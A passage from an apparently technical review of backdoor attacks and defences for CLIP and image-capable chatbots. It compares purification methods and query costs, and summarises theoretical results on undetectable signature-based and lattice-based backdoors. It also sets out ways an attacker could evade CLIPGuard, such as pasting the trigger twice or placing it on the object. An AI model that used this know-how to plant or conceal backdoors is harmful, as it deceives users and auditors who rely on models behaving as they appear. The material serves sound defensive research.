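CLIPGuard reportedly reduced the ASR of an overlay that covers every pixel from 97.34% to 6.19% on STL-10. It is harder to see why repainting a region would stop this overlay than why it would remove a patch, because masking one cell out of 64 leaves 98% of the overlay in place.

Results for BDMAE, which also masks and repaints, give reason for doubt. Shi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it cut the ASR of a patch to 1.12% but left an overlay's ASR at 99.88%. Yang and colleagues measured 96.46% for an overlay. Yu and colleagues got a better result of 30.51% on CIFAR-10, but 57.03% on Imagenette. BDMAE was also the weakest method in their test on OxfordPets.

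CLIPGuard might do better because it can repaint many segments at once. If it flags most of the image, it works more like ZIP than like a local repair, replacing almost everything with smooth or generated content. This could disable an overlay, but the model might then fail to recognise the picture. Either PA or the share of each image that CLIPGuard repainted would settle the question, but the paper includes neither. CA doesn't help much because clean images have no overlay and may have far fewer segments repainted.

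### Attackers who know the defence

Shi and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about ZIP and trains the backdoor on triggered images that have already passed through it, so the model learns to react to whatever ZIP leaves behind. Yang and colleagues also tested SampDetox against attackers who adapt to it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report no such test, although several ways around CLIPGuard seem possible.

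The simplest way to evade masking may be to paste the trigger into the image twice, which doesn't require retraining the model. If either copy is enough to produce the attacker's answer, masking one leaves the embedding close to the target, so neither cell shows a large shift. Repainting one segment at a time wouldn't reveal the trigger either. A second copy wouldn't help against ZIP or SampDetox, which alter the whole image without trying to locate the trigger.

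An attacker could also put the trigger on the object, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. If the segmenter outlines the sign and sticker as one object, CLIPGuard either leaves the sticker in place or removes the whole sign. Removing the sign would keep the model from giving the attacker's chosen answer, but an attacker who only wants a car to miss a stop sign would still succeed.

### Queries and delay

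An 8 × 8 grid requires 65 image embeddings before segmentation begins, one for the original and one for each masked cell. Each candidate segment then requires two more, one for the segment alone and one for the repainted image. The final image requires one. With ten candidates, the total is 65 + 20 + 1 = 86.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured the delay while running the model on their own computer. The next table compares their times for the ImageNet subset with the time the first stage alone would take through a service that accepts one image per request and 600 requests a minute.

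| Grid | Embeddings in stage 1 | Stage 1 through the service | Reported total on own computer | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 17 | 1.7 s | 0.54 s | 10.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 65 | 6.5 s | 0.95 s | 3.14% |
| 16 × 16 | 257 | 25.7 s | 1.62 s | 3.13% |
| 32 × 32 | 1,025 | 102.5 s | 6.87 s | 4.56% |

They recommend the 8 × 8 grid, and finer grids bring almost no benefit in this comparison. But the accuracy and ASR here match those for SCAM, the attack that uses written words, so a different grid could be best for a small patch or an overlay.

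The reported 0.95 seconds also leaves little time for Stable Diffusion. SemPurify, which runs a similar generator once per image, took 0.51 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. CLIPGuard must repaint each candidate before scoring it, so it presumably had very few candidates, used a faster setting or filled the segments with the simpler algorithm.

On a user's own computer, a delay of about a second is acceptable for many purposes, though not for a live video feed. With a remote service, the number of requests matters more than the delay. ZIP, SampDetox and SemPurify each purify the image on the user's side and send only the result, so the fees are no higher than without a defence. Yu and colleagues measured 1.04 seconds per image for ZIP and 12.2 seconds for SampDetox, although Yang and colleagues report less than a tenth of a second for a faster version of SampDetox on much smaller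 images.

| Method | What it needs from the suspect model | Requests per image | Additional models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | nothing | 1 | diffusion model |
| SampDetox | nothing | 1 | diffusion model |
| SemPurify | nothing | 1 | image tagger and text-to-image generator |
| Lite-BD | top label | 2, plus about one per frequency band if the label doesn't change | super-resolution network |
| CLIPGuard with an 8 × 8 grid | embeddings from both encoders | more than 65 | segmenter and, for large images, image generator |

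A user could reduce CLIPGuard's overhead by first running a lightweight detector such as BDetCLIP and purifying only the images it flags. Shi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for ZIP. A false alarm would then delay the result by a few seconds and perhaps reduce accuracy, instead of causing the image to be rejected. But any trigger the detector missed would reach the model unaltered.

### Chatbots that accept images

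Purification for chatbots built on an image encoder has moved towards methods that need access to the model. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) introduces CleanSight, which works on the model's attention, the internal weights that set how much each part of the input affects the answer. CleanSight requires no training, and its reported ASR is near zero on questions about images and on captioning. Customers of a remote chatbot can't use it because the service doesn't expose the attention.

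*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the parts of the image that most influence the answer, much as CLIPGuard masks sensitive regions. The defender replaces poisoned answers in the training data with the model's answers to the masked images, then fine-tunes the model on the revised data. The defender needs no additional models or data sets, but must have the model's parameters and the poisoned training data.

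Someone who can only send images to a chatbot could still purify them first. *BadToken* (2025), which presents an attack on such models, tested ZIP on a backdoored version of LLaVA with four triggers (noise, a patch, a watermark and a logo). ZIP weakened the attack somewhat but didn't stop it. The restored images looked good, but ZIP often restored the triggers too, especially the patches. In one example, the chatbot described two dogs, one in a Santa hat, as two cats.

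## What theory says about defending through queries

Experiments can only test a defence against attacks that somebody has already tried, while theoretical results can also cover untried attacks, but only under certain assumptions.

Suppose that a fraction p of random inputs contains the trigger, and that a user sends n of them to the model. Each input misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one contains it is

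1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p that a query includes the trigger is one in a billion, a million queries have about a 0.1% chance of including it at least once. The user needs about 693 million queries for an even chance. At Google's price of $0.0001 per image, those queries would cost about $69,000 and take more than two years at 600 requests a minute.

The chance of a patch appearing at random can be far below one in a billion. If every pixel is randomly black or white, the chance that a given 16 × 16-pixel square forms a particular checkerboard is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

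Searches such as trigger inversion can still succeed because a model with an ordinary backdoor usually reacts a little to patterns that resemble the trigger, and the search follows these small reactions. To defeat such a search, an attacker needs a trigger that has no effect until it is complete.

### A backdoor that queries can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build such a trigger. In the simplest version, adapted here to images, the attacker divides the pixel values into 30 groups and secretly chooses whether each group's sum should be odd or even. The model gives the attacker's answer only if all 30 sums match those choices.

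A random image matches with probability 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. The attacker can make any image match by changing at most one value per group by a single level, which nobody would see. An image with 29 correct groups gets the ordinary answer, so a defender searching through queries can't tell when an image is close to matching. With 100 groups, the probability falls to about 10⁻³⁰, and the attacker still changes at most 100 of the 150,528 values in a typical CLIP input.

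Someone who can read the network's structure could find this check and learn to use it, so Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues replace it with a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The backdoored model treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves like the original model.

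Their definition of black-box undetectability compares models from an honest training procedure with models from the attacker's procedure. A detector is any efficient program that sends inputs to a model, perhaps choosing each one in the light of earlier answers, and finally outputs 1 for "backdoor" or 0 for "no backdoor". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such detector, the difference

|Pr(output 1 for an honest model) − Pr(output 1 for a backdoored model)|

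is negligible. This means that as the security parameter k grows (roughly, the length of the keys), the difference shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power. "Efficient" means that the detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k.

The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor regardless of the training procedure. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

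The original and backdoored models give the same answer to every input without a valid signature. To notice a difference, the detector would have to send an input with a forged signature. An efficient detector would therefore break the signature scheme, which is assumed to be secure. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one, a property that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call non-replicability.

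Their paper covers classifiers and models that output a single number, but the argument doesn't seem to depend on the type of output. An encoder could return the target's embedding whenever an input contained a valid signature. A customer who receives embeddings would then be no better off than one who receives only the top label, because the output would match a clean model's on every input either of them could construct.

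### When the defender has the parameters

Someone with the parameters might notice the part of the network that verifies signatures, but they still couldn't find an input that triggers it, and retraining might not remove it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network as a somewhat larger one that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent would not change such a network, so methods like CleanCLIP would fail, though the user would notice that the loss never changed.

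It is harder to hide a backdoor from someone who examines every parameter. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues achieved this for random Fourier features, a method that multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers, takes cosines of the results, and trains only a final linear layer. Their attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding a secret pattern to any input then moves every cosine by about half a period, and since

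cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every feature changes sign, and so does the classification. The attacker can use exactly the training data and algorithm that the customer specified, and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling these numbers from honest ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

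This result doesn't carry over to CLIP, whose training adjusts all the layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers any training method, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or training data.

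| Backdoor | Training method | Undetectable to someone with | Main assumption | Can an observer reuse the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | any | queries only | one-way functions exist | no |
| Random Fourier features | random Fourier features | all parameters | certain lattice problems are hard | yes |
| Obfuscated network | any, followed by obfuscation | all parameters | one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist | no |

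Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The CLIP checkpoints that OpenAI and OpenCLIP publish aren't obfuscated, and a user who worries about this attack can refuse obfuscated models.

The backdoor for random Fourier features is easy to program. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with two standard Python libraries. On inputs of 64 numbers, the secret pattern changed 86.9% of the model's predictions, compared with 48.9% for a random pattern. With a better choice of one parameter, the secret pattern changed at least 99.8%. Without the pattern, the backdoored model's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Six statistical tests of the parameters and outputs showed no significant difference between the two models.

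This shows that the attack works, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could detect it. Collins and colleagues used general-purpose tests, and their control compared two clean models. That control shows that the tests don't raise false alarms, but a control with a cruder backdoor was needed to show that they can catch one. The largest inputs had 128 numbers, and they caution that the hardness proofs may mean little at that size.

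They also point out that the attacker adds the same pattern every time, so someone who logs inputs might notice it recurring.

Access to the parameters therefore helps against many backdoors, including nearly all of those in Feng and colleagues' tests of DECREE, but it can't guarantee that a model is clean.

### What the theorem leaves open

The attacker in these results controls training and designs the backdoor to be hard to detect. Most experiments on CLIP instead use poisoned data, with a patch or overlay as the trigger. Someone who posts poisoned pictures on the web can't add a signature check to the network, and has to rely on what the network learns from those pictures in ordinary training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that backdoors from poisoned data would probably fail their strictest definition, because existing methods can often find statistical traces of them. The theorem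 therefore doesn't show that searches for ordinary triggers can't work.

It fits a dishonest remote service much better. The operator doesn't have to change the network, since the server can check each image for a signature before passing it to a clean copy of CLIP. The customer sees only the outputs and couldn't tell the difference.

The theorem also concerns people who examine the model without a triggered input. Once an attacker sends one, the user has an image to which the clean and backdoored models respond differently. In the simple signature version, changing one pixel value in the signed part invalidates the signature and restores the ordinary answer, so a user who sent a slightly altered copy would see the label change. STRIP and SCALE-UP would probably miss this, because they look for predictions that stay unusually steady.

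Weak noise or compression could disable such a trigger even if no one has detected it, as purification does with ordinary triggers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a related defence, randomized smoothing, which replaces the model's output with its average over many noisy copies of the input. Two inputs closer than a chosen distance σ then get almost the same output. This holds for any model, however malicious, but the outputs stay accurate only if the correct answers vary smoothly between inputs.

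The defence only works against triggers smaller than σ. On a scale from 0 to 1 per colour value, changing 100 values by one level out of 255 moves an image by √100/255, or about 0.04. Changing all 768 colour values in a 16 × 16 pixel patch by 0.5 moves it by √768 × 0.5, or about 14. Smoothing is therefore much better suited to invisible triggers than to the visible patches in most CLIP experiments, since noise strong enough to cover a patch would ruin many clean images. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger change, or use error-correcting codes so that the signature survives some damage.

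### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that smoothing has another weakness. An attacker who wants the wrong answer for one particular image can corrupt the model's answers for everything near it, so averaging those answers still gives a wrong result. Accuracy on other images would hardly change.

Their alternative sends the model inputs that the attacker couldn't have anticipated. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses

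x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

asking the program for each of the three results. A single attempt fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input:

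1. Pick two random points on a line through the input of interest, in such a way that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input.
2. Ask the model for its answers at both points, draw a straight line through them, and read off the value at the input of interest.
3. Repeat this several times and take the median.

A model that is accurate on average will be accurate at most of the random points, even if the attacker has corrupted its answer to the input that matters. The method needs no parameters and no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on input size.

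The method magnifies small errors because the random points tend to lie far from the input of interest. The basic theorem allows the error to grow by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of input values. For a CLIP image, that factor is about three million. Guaranteeing an answer within 0.1 would require the model to be accurate to about 0.00000003 on most inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce the growth if the noise in the correct answers is harmless, and extend the method to polynomials, where errors can grow much faster.

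They also have a method that produces a whole clean model. It applies to functions of yes-or-no inputs that are sums of a limited number of strong, simple patterns, such as small decision trees. The user queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimates the weight of each from trusted labelled examples, so this method needs clean data.

All these methods need the suspect model to be accurate on average, which a user can check with a modest number of labelled examples. They also need the correct answers to have a known mathematical form and the inputs to be spread evenly over a known set. Photographs don't meet the last condition, because images drawn evenly from all possible pixel values look like television static, and we can't infer CLIP's answers to static from its accuracy on photographs. There is also no reason to think that "contains a goldfish" is close to a linear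 function of pixel values.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues consider the case where correct answers follow no pattern, so knowing the answer for one input doesn't help predict the answer for any other. In that case, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting new labelled examples, and the user might as well train a model from scratch. The results therefore show that removal without detection is possible in principle, but they don't yet provide a defence for CLIP.

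### Triggers and ordinary features

Detection needs assumptions too, even when the trigger is visible. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet's training set and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier tended to label an image as a cat if someone added a hat to it. The altered training images were still correctly labeled, and cats in hats do exist, so apart from the attacker's intention, nothing is clearly wrong with the data.

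An attacker may not need to change the data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". They argue that without some assumption about the data or the attack, no method can distinguish a trigger from any other feature. The apparently accidental birthday cake trigger in CC3M and the misleading written words in CLIPGuard's tests are similar cases.

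Khaddaj and colleagues identify assumptions behind four families of defence:

- Triggered images form a separate group in the model's internal representation.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as being small.
- Training on triggered images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones.
- Features that appear in many clean images are enough for good accuracy.

An attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes can try to violate it. The hat, for example, isn't small.

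They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with a certain feature when the training set contains k other images with that feature. The feature's strength is

g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the model. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, they argue, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defence would have no reason to flag the weaker one. To illustrate the definition, they trained 100,000 small models on random halves of a poisoned data set. Someone who has only a finished CLIP model can't measure strength this way, because it requires the training data.

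Their paper is about finding poisoned examples in training sets for supervised classifiers, but the argument applies equally to a defence that examines a finished model or an incoming image. A defence without clean data has to get its definition of normal from somewhere else. ZIP and SampDetox use a generator trained on other people's pictures. DECREE is based on the assumption that a backdoor needs only a small mask, and CLIPGuard on the assumption that triggers affect the embedding more than ordinary objects do.

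"No clean data" can therefore mean that the user doesn't have to supply any, but the defence must still rely on some information about clean images or triggers. Users should ask what the defence assumes and whether that holds for the images their product receives. For instance, a generator trained on holiday photographs may be a poor guide to what is normal in X-rays.

Even with clean data, someone has to decide which associations the product should rely on. A thousand trustworthy photographs can show how often hats and cats appear together, but not whether the model should associate them.

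### How much access an audit needs

Users who can't inspect a model may rely on an outside auditor. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that such auditors need more than query access. Auditors who have the parameters can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to expose hidden behaviour. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have information about how the developer trained and deployed the model, including documentation, code, data and the results of internal tests.

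The signature backdoor supports their case because no efficient black-box audit can detect it, whereas an auditor with the parameters might notice the added signature check. For a remote service, the auditor would also need to inspect the server's code, since the check could sit outside the network.

Developers can object that sharing parameters risks leaking them. Casper and colleagues reply that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce this risk. An auditor could, for example, run tests on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the model.

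Even complete access to the parameters doesn't guarantee that an audit will find a backdoor, as the backdoor for random Fourier features shows. But the known white-box results cover only a few simple methods and obfuscated networks, while the black-box theorem covers every training procedure. Nobody has shown that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinary CLIP checkpoint from every efficient examination of its parameters.

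A black-box audit can also prove that something is wrong with a model. If an auditor finds a patch that makes the model classify almost every picture as a stop sign, the customer has good reason to reject it, whatever its parameters are. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because it only rules out the kinds of trigger it could have found.

Records of training might partly make up for the limits of queries. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a supplier ran an agreed training algorithm correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, unless the customer supplied them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. It also helps only if the customer already knows how the model should be trained and is paying the supplier for computing power. Most users of a third-party CLIP depend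 on the supplier's expertise, so they have no agreed algorithm to check against.
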